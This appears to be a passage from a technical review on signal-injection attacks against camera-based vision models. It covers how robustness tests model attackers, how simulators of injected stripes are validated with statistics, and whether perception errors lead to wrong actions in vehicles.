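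A budget of 60 levels would include the example stripe, but it would also let every other value in the picture move by 60 levels, so the model would have to resist many changes that no stripe causes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that training for larger budgets can lower both robustness to unfamiliar attacks and accuracy on undisturbed images. They trained classifiers on worst-case changes of up to a given number of levels, then tested them on six other kinds of attack, such as simulated fog, snow and warping. With a budget of 4 levels, the average score on the unfamiliar attacks was 42.3, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model. With 16 levels it fell to 37.5, and with 32 to 31.8. Accuracy on undisturbed images fell from 86.7 per cent for the ordinary model to 70.8 per cent at 32 levels. Meanwhile, the score on small pixel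 changes rose from 72.1 at 4 levels to 89.1 at 16, so a tester who looked only at that score would have missed both declines.

Gilmer's team argues that a useful set of rules must be non-trivial, meaning that neither side has a practical strategy that always wins. A test that allows every image fails this requirement because it gives the attacker such a strategy. The tester has to derive the allowed images from the physics instead, by deciding which signals an attacker could send and working out which images result. These images form the set J(s).

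A later version of *Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines its digital attacks by limiting the settings of a distortion, such as the brightness of each simulated snowflake, but not the resulting change in pixel values. For lost rows, the settings would be the number and position of the missing rows, and simulators can generate images from these settings.

Xiao and colleagues describe the possible combinations of attack signals as virtually infinite, so a set built from known attacks will be incomplete. They also show that some effects are not additive, for instance when a component's output is stuck at its maximum. The same signal can therefore produce a different δ in every picture, so a tester cannot record the pattern once and add it to other photographs.

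### What a realistic attacker may do

According to Gilmer's team, the researchers who popularised the small perturbation budget intended it as a toy problem that was easy to score, not as a description of real attackers, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Dozens of later papers on defences kept the rule and presented it as a matter of security. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would need to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Pirates who stream a boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture, and spammers can draw an image from scratch.

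The team instead sorts attackers by what they can start from and what they must preserve. By that scheme, someone who injects a signal into a car's camera does not choose the starting image, which is whatever street scene is in front of the camera. They need not keep the change small, because there may be nobody in the car looking at the picture. Only the signal and the camera limit what they can do. At an access gate where a guard watches the monitor, the picture would also have to avoid arousing suspicion, which rules out a purple stripe but perhaps not a faint band.

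Gilmer's team also asks whether an attacker has an easier option. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, without knowing any machine learning. The same question applies to signal injection, because many of the published attacks needed special equipment within a few centimetres of the camera.

### Three meanings of "evade"

Whether signal injection can evade a robustness test depends on what "evade" means. In the sense used so far, an attack evades a test if it produces images outside the tested set. Most of the injections described earlier do this without the attacker trying to defeat the test.

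An attack can also evade a data integrity check. A digital signature on the finished image proves that nobody has altered the file since the camera signed it. If the false signal arrived before then, the signature is still valid but the picture is false. When rows are lost, the link's check digits detect the damage, but the model still receives what looks like a complete picture. Zhang and colleagues found that their camera systems did not show the user which rows were missing, so to identify them they had to compare each attacked picture with a clean one of the same scene.

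Finally, an attack can work over time or through feedback. The test applies C to one finished image, so it cannot cover a laser that disrupts the exposure of later frames, or a false camera movement that makes a drone follow the wrong person. A larger perturbation set would not help, because the test would still score each image separately.

An attack can fit one of these senses but not another. A purple stripe is far outside the usual budget, but a simple check for odd colours might catch it. Very weak interference with a CCD's readout could stay inside the budget and pass every check on the file.

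### Signals tuned to a model and signals that are not

A digital adversarial example comes from a search for the model's weak points, but many injected images are made without such a search. In most of the electromagnetic experiments on CMOS cameras, the researchers caused stripes or bands in the images and then recorded the models' outputs.

Disturbances can be harmful even when they aren't tuned to a particular model. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, added simulated stripes to driving photographs without tuning them to the models they tested. The table shows the results for HybridNets in clear weather. HybridNets detects traffic objects and marks the area where a car can drive.

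| Stripes | Object detection (mAP50) | Drivable area (score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| 13 to 20 | 0.250 | 0.790 |

Each row comes from a different random selection of photographs, but the selections are large and two other models gave much the same pattern. The damage depends heavily on the task, so a single robustness score for "stripes" would hide the differences between tasks.

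Other injections are tuned to the model under test. Ji's team searched for a blur that would fool the detector, and Bouzidi and colleagues adjusted the position and width of simulated stripes to confuse object trackers they had full access to. A real attacker may not be able to reproduce the tuned blur or stripes, particularly without seeing the camera's output or knowing when a frame begins, so the test result is closer to an upper limit on the attack's success than to a forecast of it.

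The distinction affects which existing test is the better guide. Kaufmann's team compared random and optimised versions of its distortions. The random versions did moderate damage, and models that resisted them also tended to do well on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of images with common corruptions. The optimised versions did far more damage, and the set of models that resisted them was closer to the set that resists small pixel changes. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image classifiers, likewise treats resistance to common corruptions and to adversarial examples as separate properties. For an untuned injection, a corruption test is probably the closer match, though its usual noise, blur and weather effects resemble acoustic blur more than lost rows.

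As Gilmer's team points out, an attack procedure that ignores the model produces a fixed distribution of images, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the attacker adapts to each new model, the distribution changes whenever the defender retrains.

### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

Hardening a model against small pixel changes might also help it handle injected images in practice, but robustness to those changes doesn't prove that the model will withstand injection. Only experiments can settle whether the hardening helps.

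Gilmer's team got a discouraging result in an early experiment on the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and the median number of tries before the classifier made an error was six. They needed no access to the model's internals.

Glitch, an attack in Kaufmann's collection, is the closest standard test to a coloured stripe. It greys the image, divides it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours separately in each bar. The attacker optimises it with full access to the model. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each model still classified correctly. "Hardened" means that researchers trained the model on worst-case small changes.

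| Model | Undisturbed | Small pixel changes | Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50, hardened | 54.5 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-base, hardened | 76.1 | 58.0 | 12.9 |
| ViT-base, hardened | 76.8 | 57.1 | 13.8 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3 | 0.0 | 23.8 |

The two ResNet-50 rows are the fairest comparison because the network is the same. Hardening raised its score on Glitch from almost nothing to 14.4 per cent, so some robustness did carry over, but its score on undisturbed pictures fell by about 22 points. Across different networks, though, the score on small changes predicts the Glitch score poorly. ConvNeXt-base has the best score on small changes but does worse on Glitch than two unhardened models that score zero on small changes. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is also a newer and larger network, so its lead does not show that hardening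 does harm.

Dai's team also reports that training against known attacks gave weak protection against unfamiliar ones, and that further training on a new attack could undo some of the protection against earlier ones. These experiments used smaller image collections and twelve types of attack, including Glitch. The team reduced both problems by adding a training penalty that grows as an attack moves the model's raw output scores further from those for the clean image.

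The same team derived a limit on how far apart the results for two attacks can be. Applied to injection and a digital attack, it reads

L(injection) − L(digital) ≤ M × (d(injection) + d(digital)) + D

Here L is the model's average loss, a measure of error, under each attack, and d is the average maximum distance that the attack can move the model's raw output scores. M depends on how steeply the loss rises as the scores move, and D is a statistical margin that shrinks as the number of test images grows. If both attacks barely move the scores, the two losses must be close, and a good digital result also holds for injection. But d(injection) is unknown until someone runs the model on injected images, so the formula cannot replace that test.

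*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on blur. Models trained further on blurred pictures became better at classifying new blurred pictures, but their accuracy on noisy pictures hardly changed, while training on noise improved accuracy on noisy pictures and hardly changed it on blurred ones. The blur and noise were ordinary random corruptions, so the result does not directly apply to models hardened against worst-case changes. Still, it suggests that a model's resistance to fine noise is no reason to expect resistance to the blur caused by signal injection into a camera's stabiliser.

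No published study appears to have tested whether models hardened against small pixel changes also resist signal injection. Zhang's team improved models by training them on simulated stripes, but the training and the test used the same kind of disturbance. It is also hard to predict from theory whether hardened models would resist injection. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied missing pixels and coloured stripes separately because researchers still poorly understood why electromagnetic injection misleads models. A fairly simple experiment would be to run a hardened and an ordinary version of the same network on the same injected pictures and compare how much accuracy each one loses.

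## Simulating injection so that models can be tested

Comparing two models on the same injected pictures requires a supply of such pictures, and few exist. Radio waves and sound can affect a vision model only through a camera, so a tester can attack a camera, save the pictures and run any number of models on them.

For *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues put a camera on a bridge over a road where gates slowed the traffic. They took photographs in pairs, one clean and one under attack, as close together in time as they could. They collected 94 pairs this way and added 85 from the *GlitchHiker* experiments, which used driving scenes shown on a monitor. At least three annotators labelled the people, cars, trucks and buses in the pictures.

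The team trained three detectors further on the clean photographs and tested them on the attacked ones. On one of the two collections, the mAP of Co-DETR, a transformer, fell only from 90.3 to 88.4, while that of YOLOv8 fell from 68.0 to 31.1. The other collection showed a similar contrast. Some of Co-DETR's resilience may come from training on the clean version of each attacked photograph. The public versions of the two models had not been trained on these scenes, and on the street pairs their losses were closer, 15 per cent for Co-DETR and 22 per cent for YOLOv8.

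Direct testing is therefore possible but slow. In their paper on simulation, Zhang and colleagues report that collecting each attacked picture by hand took 96 seconds, because somebody had to set up the signal before every photograph. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take eleven days of continuous work, which would have to be repeated for each new camera. Their simulator needs 0.49 seconds per picture, or less than an hour and a half for the same number. It also works on public datasets that are already labelled.

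### Deleting rows from a raw image

The purple stripes in CMOS pictures appear when rows are lost between the sensor and the processor. The simulator, which Zhang's team first published in 2024 and revised in 2026, imitates this loss by deleting a given list of rows from a raw image, closing the gaps and adding filler at the bottom to restore the height. Ordinary demosaicing then produces the stripes, because it assigns colours by position and has no information about the missing rows.

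Six rows are enough to show the effect. In the Bayer pattern, rows 1, 3 and 5 hold green and red values, and rows 2, 4 and 6 hold blue and green ones. Suppose rows 2 and 5 go missing, and copies of the first two rows fill the space at the bottom:

| Position | Pattern the processor expects | Row now in that position | Values in that row | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green-red | Row 1 | Green-red | Correct |
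| 2 | Blue-green | Row 3 | Green-red | False |
| 3 | Green-red | Row 4 | Blue-green | False |
| 4 | Blue-green | Row 6 | Blue-green | Correct |
| 5 | Green-red | Copy of row 1 | Green-red | Correct |
| 6 | Blue-green | Copy of row 2 | Blue-green | Correct |

The stripe covers positions 2 and 3. In a larger image, losing only rows 2 and 502 would leave a stripe almost 500 rows high.

The filler is a simplification, because a real camera leaves rows from another frame at the bottom of the image, and a simulator working from a single photograph cannot reproduce them.

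The labels need correcting as well. If ten rows vanish above a car, the car moves up by ten rows, and the tester has to move its bounding box up too. If some of the rows vanish from the car itself, the box also has to shrink. Otherwise a detector that located the car exactly would score lower because its prediction would overlap poorly with the label.

Public collections hold finished pictures, so Zhang and colleagues first used existing conversion software to turn each one back into an estimated raw image. The software's developers reported a similarity above 0.99 between original pictures and pictures converted to raw and back. The round trip therefore loses little, but the estimated raw values may still differ from what the original camera measured.

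### Swapping colours in a finished image

Liao and colleagues avoid that conversion. Their simulator starts from a finished picture and takes one red, one blue and two green values from each block of two by two pixels. Inside a stripe, it swaps the green values with the red and blue ones. A step similar to demosaicing then fills in the remaining colours. The green leaf from the earlier example turns the same purple as when a row is lost.

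The method assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar values, which is not true at sharp edges. It also changes the colours after white balance, whereas a real attack changes them before. The order matters because white balance multiplies the colours by different factors. If a pixel has raw values of 60 for red and 100 for green, and the camera multiplies red by 1.5 and leaves green alone, the finished values are 90 and 100. Swapping them gives a red value of 100. In a real attack, white balance multiplies the green value of 100 as if it were red, which gives 150. The simulated stripe is therefore paler than the real one.

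### How closely the simulated stripes match real ones

To check their simulator, Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 COCO pictures on a monitor and photographed them with and without an attack. They used structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and gives 1 for identical images. The table shows the average scores.

| Images compared | Raw | After reconstruction |
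|---|---|---|
| Two clean photographs of the same picture | About 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real attack and simulated attack | About 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real attack and random row loss | About 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Real attack and clean photograph | About 0.5 | Below 0.67 |

Two clean photographs score only 0.9 against each other because of camera noise, so the simulated raw images were about as close to the real ones as they could be.

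But the team gave the simulator the lost rows, which they had worked out by subtracting each attacked image from a clean one and finding the edges of the bright bands in the difference. The score of 0.9 shows that row loss explains nearly everything the attack did to these raw images, which is good evidence about the mechanism. The test didn't measure whether the simulator can predict which rows an attack will remove.

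For the same reason, the low score for random row loss is only weak evidence against it. Two real attacks on the same picture could also lose different rows and score poorly against each other. For testing, simulated stripes need to have realistic numbers, widths and positions overall. Neither team reports comparing simulated and real stripes in this way, and Zhang's team placed the stripes at random when it later measured how vulnerable different models were.

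Both teams also compared the effects on detectors. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven detectors and a similar number of segmentation models, which outline each object pixel by pixel, on the real and simulated pictures. They compared the scores using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups were alike. The 18 p-values ranged from 0.094 to 0.767, all above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally call a difference significant.

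Liao and colleagues reused the attacked photographs that Zhang's team had taken, and entered the number and location of the real stripes into their own simulator. They compared how far the scores of 12 detectors fell under real and simulated attack, using a t-test, which compares averages. Their nine p-values ranged from 0.373 to 0.950. Neither team found a significant difference, and Zhang's team described the simulated images in its abstract as "statistically indistinguishable" from real ones.

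### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A non-significant result may mean that the groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. A researcher who wanted to report no difference could therefore get that result by testing three detectors instead of eleven.

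The Mann-Whitney test can also miss a difference between scores on real and simulated pictures, because it ignores which scores came from the same detector. Each detector was scored on both, so the natural comparison is within each detector. If a simulator lowered every detector's score by four points too little, the test could fail to detect the error, because the detectors differ from one another by much more than that.

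The p-values from Zhang's team even weakly suggest a consistent difference. If each detector had scored nearly the same on both kinds of picture, the test would have returned values close to 1, but 17 of the 18 values are below 0.4. These tests share models and pictures, so they are far from 18 separate pieces of evidence.

As Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, a researcher running an equivalence test first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Unlike in an ordinary significance test, the researcher then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and looks for evidence against this in both directions. With the usual 5 per cent error rate, this amounts to calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies inside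 the margin.

Suppose 12 detectors each have a difference d, the fall in mAP under simulated stripes minus the fall under real ones. Let the average of d be 0.01 and its standard deviation 0.04. The 90 per cent interval is

0.01 ± 1.80 × 0.04 ÷ √12, or about −0.011 to 0.031

where 1.80 is the standard multiplier for 12 values. An ordinary t-test on these invented numbers gives a p-value of about 0.4, well short of significance. Yet with a margin of 0.03 the equivalence test fails, because the interval extends slightly beyond it. With a margin of 0.05 it succeeds.

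Testers therefore have to choose the margin to suit the purpose of the test, before anyone looks at the results. A buyer choosing between two detectors whose scores under attack differ by 0.04 cannot use a simulator that may be wrong by 0.05. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a design that would suit the stripe simulators. It compared two methods on each of ten models, averaged the differences and required the 90 per cent interval to lie within 0.03 of zero.

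If researchers didn't fix a margin in advance, as in the stripe studies, they can still report the smallest margin their data would support. In the invented example, that margin is about 0.031. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports such a margin for a different question, about language models. Both stripe teams could probably calculate theirs from the scores they already have.

An equivalence test also needs enough data to be likely to succeed. Knopov and Shvai describe an experiment in which two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not confirm equivalence within 0.01. With only two training runs per method, the test had about a 3 per cent chance of confirming it. An 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

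Averaging over many detectors can also hide a simulator's errors. If the simulator is too harsh on one design and too lenient on another, the errors cancel, and the simulator passes even though it ranks the two designs wrongly. Checking each detector separately over many photographs would catch this. More photographs of the same kind would not show whether the simulation also matches real attacks in street scenes at night. That would require pictures of such scenes taken during real attacks.

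### A simulation that looked too mild

A study of robot arms shows the risk of judging informally whether simulated attacks match real ones. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. It simulated six camera attacks, including purple stripes and acoustic blur, and then carried out real attacks on an arm in the laboratory.

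In the simulator, even the strongest purple stripes kept the success rates of three of the four models within seven percentage points of their clean results on every set of tasks. On the real arm, the same three models completed 8, 10 and 10 of ten attempts without an attack, and 0, 6 and 0 with the stripes. Simulated blur also affected these models less than real blur, under which they completed one of 30 attempts in total.

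Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as showing "strong alignment". The results align in that attacks did harm in both settings, but a developer who relied on the simulated stripes would have judged three models nearly immune. The simulator may not be the only cause of this gap. The task in the physical tests was different, and the team had retrained the models for it on only an hour of recorded movements, which may have made them easier to disrupt. The real stripes may also have been more severe than the simulated ones.

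### Which tasks suffered most from simulated stripes

Zhang and colleagues used their simulator to compare five kinds of task, testing three models on each with one to 20 stripes per picture. The table shows the drop in each model's score as a percentage of its clean score.

| Task | Measure | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | mAP50 | YOLOv8, 19% | Mask R-CNN and DETR, 51% |
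| Segmentation | mAP50 | RTMDet, 10% | Mask R-CNN, 53% |
| Image classification | Accuracy | Inception v3, 16% | ResNet50, 31% |
| Face recognition | Accuracy | AdaFace, 6% | FaceNet, 22% |
| Depth estimation | Structural similarity | Depth Anything, 0% | BTS and DPT, about 1% |

The team suggests that detection and segmentation suffer most because the model has to locate each object as well as recognise it. Results also vary a good deal between models for the same task, and the type of network does not explain the differences. On the bridge photographs, the transformer Co-DETR held up best, and Zhang and colleagues credited its design. DETR is also a transformer, but it lost half its score here, far more than YOLOv8.

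The result for depth estimation, the task of estimating how far away each part of the scene is, looks better than it should. The team notes that the scoring used the correct answers to mask part of each prediction, which may hide errors. A similarity score of 0.91 instead of 0.93 also doesn't show how many metres the estimates are off by.

Other camera disturbances do affect depth estimation, so the stripe results are not enough to conclude that it is safe from signal injection. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eight simulated disturbances to the camera images of five systems that combine a camera with radar. Four were motion blurs modelled on *Poltergeist*, and the others were ordinary blurs and the distortion from an extra lens. As a group, the disturbances substantially degraded both object detection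 and depth estimation, although the radar data were intact.

Liao and colleagues used their colour swap for the driving tests described earlier. In clear weather, severe stripes cut HybridNets' detection score from 0.755 to 0.250 but harmed its drivable-area score much less. The loss in detection was similar in all five kinds of weather, with severe stripes cutting scores by between 56 and 67 per cent when averaged over three models.

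The type of road mattered more, especially with few stripes. Mild stripes lowered the models' detection scores by 22 per cent on highways and 10 per cent on city streets. The team suggests that cluttered city scenes make a model attend to finer details, which protects it. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that vehicles on a highway are further away and look smaller. Small objects were the easiest to hide in the earlier experiments with laser stripes.

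### Missing rows and false colours

A lost row removes some of the picture and gives other parts the wrong colours. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang and colleagues used simulation to separate these two effects, which always occur together in the real attack. They took 495 ImageNet photographs, removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the rows, and made one version with coloured stripes and one without. They measured the accuracy of a single transformer classifier on both.

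The false colours accounted for about 74 per cent of the fall in accuracy, and the missing rows for the rest. The colours' share is probably higher in typical attacks, which lose far fewer rows. Losing only about 30 rows, in an image that may have more than a thousand, is enough to produce fifteen stripes, and everything inside those stripes has the wrong colours.

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of damage add together, and it covers one classifier and one task. A detector that relies on outlines might react differently.

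Kang and colleagues also tried a repair that replaces each missing pixel with the median of the surrounding three-by-three block. This recovered part of the lost accuracy when the damage was moderate, but less as more rows disappeared. In the simulation, the researchers knew which pixels were missing, whereas a real system would first have to find them.

### Searching for the worst blur

The stripe studies placed their disturbances at random, so they measured roughly the average damage. In their 2026 study of trackers, Bouzidi and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging blur within a range based on published attacks. They used the same kind of step-by-step search that produces digital adversarial examples, but restricted it to blurs.

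For MOTR, one of the five trackers, the overall score on a collection of pedestrian videos fell from 58.6 to 45.1. That score combines how well the tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. The score for finding people fell only from 49.9 to 47.4, while the score for identities fell from 70.4 to 44.2. Scoring each frame separately would have missed most of the harm. Samba's overall score fell slightly more than MOTR's, from 62.9 to 49.0, and the other three trackers lost between 5.9 and 8.9 points.

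This kind of search can show a developer how badly a model could fail. However, its result depends heavily on the permitted range, and the team did not physically test whether a camera would produce the blurs the search found.

### Training on simulated attacks

Simulated pictures that reveal a weakness might also help to correct it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 COCO pictures, 700 for training and 300 for testing. They trained one copy of each detector further on clean pictures and another on pictures with simulated stripes. The table gives the mAP.

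| Detector | Original, clean pictures | Original, stripes | Trained on clean pictures, stripes | Trained on stripes, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on stripes raised DETR's score under attack from 0.16 to 0.22, recovering about a third of what it had lost to the stripes. YOLOX also recovered a third, and Faster R-CNN less than a quarter. The fairest comparison is with the copies that had the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. Compared with those copies, the models trained on stripes scored 0.09 higher for DETR and 0.07 higher for YOLOX, but only 0.02 higher for Faster R-CNN.

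The published results do not include the retrained detectors' scores on clean pictures, so any loss of accuracy on those pictures is unknown. A detector that handles stripes better but misses more cars in clean pictures might be less useful overall.

Lu and colleagues mixed simulated attacks into 30 per cent of the training data for their robot models, and measured an average loss of about 3 per cent in performance without attacks. One of the models, OpenVLA, had failed almost every task under medium simulated blur. After this training, it succeeded in 57, 67, 46 and 8 per cent of attempts on the four sets of tasks. The team describes this as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances, but the tests used the same six kinds of simulated attack as the training.

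These results conflict with the untested claim by Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues, a mostly Los Alamos team, that adversarial training is ineffective against acoustic attacks. They argue that the attack distorts how the picture is captured and does not alter the pixels directly. This argument is weak because the model still receives a picture with different pixel values, and a developer can train on similar pictures. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to the usual adversarial training, which uses small worst-case pixel changes, since nobody has shown that such training helps against injection.

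Still, the successful models were both trained and tested on synthetic attacks. A model could learn some peculiarity of the simulator, such as the exact shade of its stripes, and become no more robust to attacks on a real camera. Zhang and colleagues say that whether the training helps against real attacks remains an open question. The 94 pairs of bridge photographs would allow a first check with little extra work, because the attacked pictures and their labels already exist.

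### What the simulators leave out

Both stripe simulators reproduce only the false colours caused by lost rows. The rainbow bands that Zhang and colleagues produced in a CMOS camera appeared without any lost rows, so deleting rows cannot reproduce them. A model that passes a test on simulated stripes has not been tested on those bands, or on the false shapes that attackers can inject into CCD images.

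The simulations also use much simpler image signal processing than real products do. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on one well-known demosaicing method, and acknowledge that they do not account for the variety of white balance, noise reduction and compression in real cameras. Even with this simple processing, the similarity between real and simulated attacks fell from about 0.9 in the raw images to 0.80 after demosaicing. A carmaker could avoid this problem by deleting rows from its own cameras' raw images and running its own processing on the result.

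The largest gap lies between the signal and the lost rows. No published formula predicts, from the attacker's signal and distance, how many rows a camera will lose or where. The probability that an attack makes a model fail is

P(failure) = Σ P(e) × P(failure | e)

where e is an image-level effect, such as three stripes or fifteen, and the sum runs over all the possible effects. Simulation estimates the last term, the chance of failure once the effect is in the picture. Suppose an attack left mild stripes in 20 per cent of frames and severe ones in 5 per cent, and the model failed on 10 per cent of the mildly striped frames and half of the severe ones. It would then fail in 4.5 per cent of all frames because of the stripes. The first two figures can come only from attacks on the actual camera.

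Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University is an author of *Anti-ESIA*, the bridge study, the paper on rainbow bands and both stripe simulators. *GlitchHiker* and the bridge study share several authors at Zhejiang University, two of whom also contributed to *Phantom Menace* or to the original papers on the attacks it simulates. Teams outside this group carried out the tracking and radar studies, but they based their simulations on the published attacks and did not attack a camera themselves. No laboratory outside the group appears to have compared simulated stripes with photographs from cameras it attacked itself.

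## Whether a corrupted image leads to a wrong action in vehicles and scanners

A vision model's mistake does harm only if a machine or a person acts on it. A car may miss a pedestrian in one picture, find them in the next and brake in time. A warehouse scanner that fails to read a barcode may simply try again. The chance that an attack on a camera causes harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(wrong action | model fails) × P(harm | wrong action)

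Most studies of signal injection measure only how often the model fails, not how often a failure makes the car act wrongly or how often a wrong action causes an accident. The numbers in this example are therefore invented. If a model fails in 80 per cent of attacks, the car acts wrongly after 5 per cent of those failures, and one wrong action in ten causes an accident, then 0.4 per cent of attacks end in an accident. Liao and colleagues, who studied simulated stripes, give the example of a motorbike hidden from a car's detector, "potentially leading to an accident", but they tested only the effect on perception scores.

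### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures the result of its last action and corrects the remaining error. If the camera shows that the car is 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre, the controller steers slightly right and checks the next image. One false image causes a small steering movement, which the next correct images undo. Xiao and colleagues give the example of drones, whose flight controllers are immune to most of the rapid oscillations that sound induces in a gyroscope. A controller can also predict roughly what it should measure next, so a large mismatch can trigger an alarm or a safe mode.

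But the controller also corrects errors that do not exist. A persistent false reading is worse than noise, especially from a sensor that measures a rate of change. If a gyroscope falsely reports a turn of 2 degrees per second, the estimated heading is wrong by 20 degrees after ten seconds. If a camera shows the lane 30 centimetres too far to the left, the error does not grow, but the car may drive 30 centimetres off centre for as long as the false picture lasts.

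Some driving models output a steering angle directly, which leaves fewer stages to catch a mistake. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), most attacks that caused a wrong steering angle made the vehicle leave its path, and some made it hit objects such as side walls. The survey covers attacks that affected the whole vehicle, so it probably overstates how often a model's error leads to a crash.

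### Sensor fusion

Most self-driving cars combine cameras with other sensors, such as radar and LiDAR. A common method gives each measurement a weight that falls as its uncertainty rises. Suppose a disturbed camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 40 metres and the radar measures it as 20. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 30 metres. If the radar has four times the camera's weight, the estimate is (40 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5 = 24 metres. The system may instead reject the camera's value because the two measurements differ so much.

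This protection fails if the false reading comes from the sensor that the system weights most heavily. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack on a system that combined GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and motion sensor readings were both uncertain, the system relied mainly on GPS, and false GPS signals could take over the position estimate. For some tasks, no other sensor can replace the camera. Radar and LiDAR cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so they cannot correct a camera that shows red as green.

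Researchers have seldom tested how much sensor fusion helps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 59 published attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been evaluated with fusion. In their own software test, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that combines camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. This showed that fusion needs current data as well as correct data.

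### Tracking over several frames

A tracker normally keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it, and many trackers require several detections before adding a new object. Both rules filter out single-frame errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues count an attack as reliable over time only if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of frames. By that standard, the acoustic attack on a phone in a moving car was reliable at hiding objects but not at creating them.

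The same memory can also make an error worse. A tracker fills the gaps between detections, so a false object that appears in most frames can become a continuous one. In another software test, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second of recorded driving. The tracker handles cars and motorcycles separately, so it discarded the car's history and started a new track. That track was too short for the next program to forecast the car's path. In the *Banshee* attack on drones, which exploited a similar weakness, the tracker switched to the wrong person even though the detections were correct.

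A false object has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, but close objects are harder to distort because they fill more of the picture. Real driving software also has filters that laboratory pipelines often lack. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, smooths each object's path and may not forecast the motion of an object that is hardly moving.

### Tests on complete driving systems

The road tests of signal injection described earlier measured what the software recognised, but not whether a car braked or steered wrongly. The best evidence on whether recognition errors lead to wrong actions comes from printed patterns on road signs. Although these patterns are not signal injection, the errors they cause pass through the same later stages.

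Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs covered with adversarial patterns and measured how often four detectors found them at distances from 4 to 45 metres. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a route planner and feedback control. The attacks had success rates of 5.2 to 71.2 per cent against the detectors, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds, because it always started tracking the sign while it still had room to brake. At 30 miles an hour it needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

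Most of the 71.2 per cent miss rate would have occurred without the attack, so its contrast with zero is less striking than it looks. The figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, found nothing beyond 20 metres even without an attack. The same average for the clean sign is about 66 per cent, so the pattern added only about five points, too small a change to make more than a few cars run a stop sign.

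The later stages did not stop every attack. Patterns designed with the braking distance in mind raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The car's behaviour depends mostly on what it detects just before it has to brake, so a success rate averaged over all distances can overstate or understate an attack's effect.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same group, then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used patterns meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models. They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, each three times, at walking pace in bright daylight. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded an average of 51.6 per cent of the time when transferred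 from one research model to another.

Three of the four cars remembered signs by location. After seeing a sign for one second, they still displayed it correctly when they drove past its position a minute later. If q is the chance that an attack succeeds at any one moment and the car has n separate chances to read the sign, the chances of success on the whole approach are

hiding a sign: qⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

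If a vehicle has 20 chances to detect a sign on each approach, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time succeeds on only 12 per cent of approaches, because it must work all 20 times. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so a 10 per cent success rate at each chance is enough to succeed on 88 per cent of approaches.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, however. All six attacks tried on the one car without memory failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Some attacks may have failed because the attackers designed their patterns on public models, and such patterns often don't work on an unfamiliar model.

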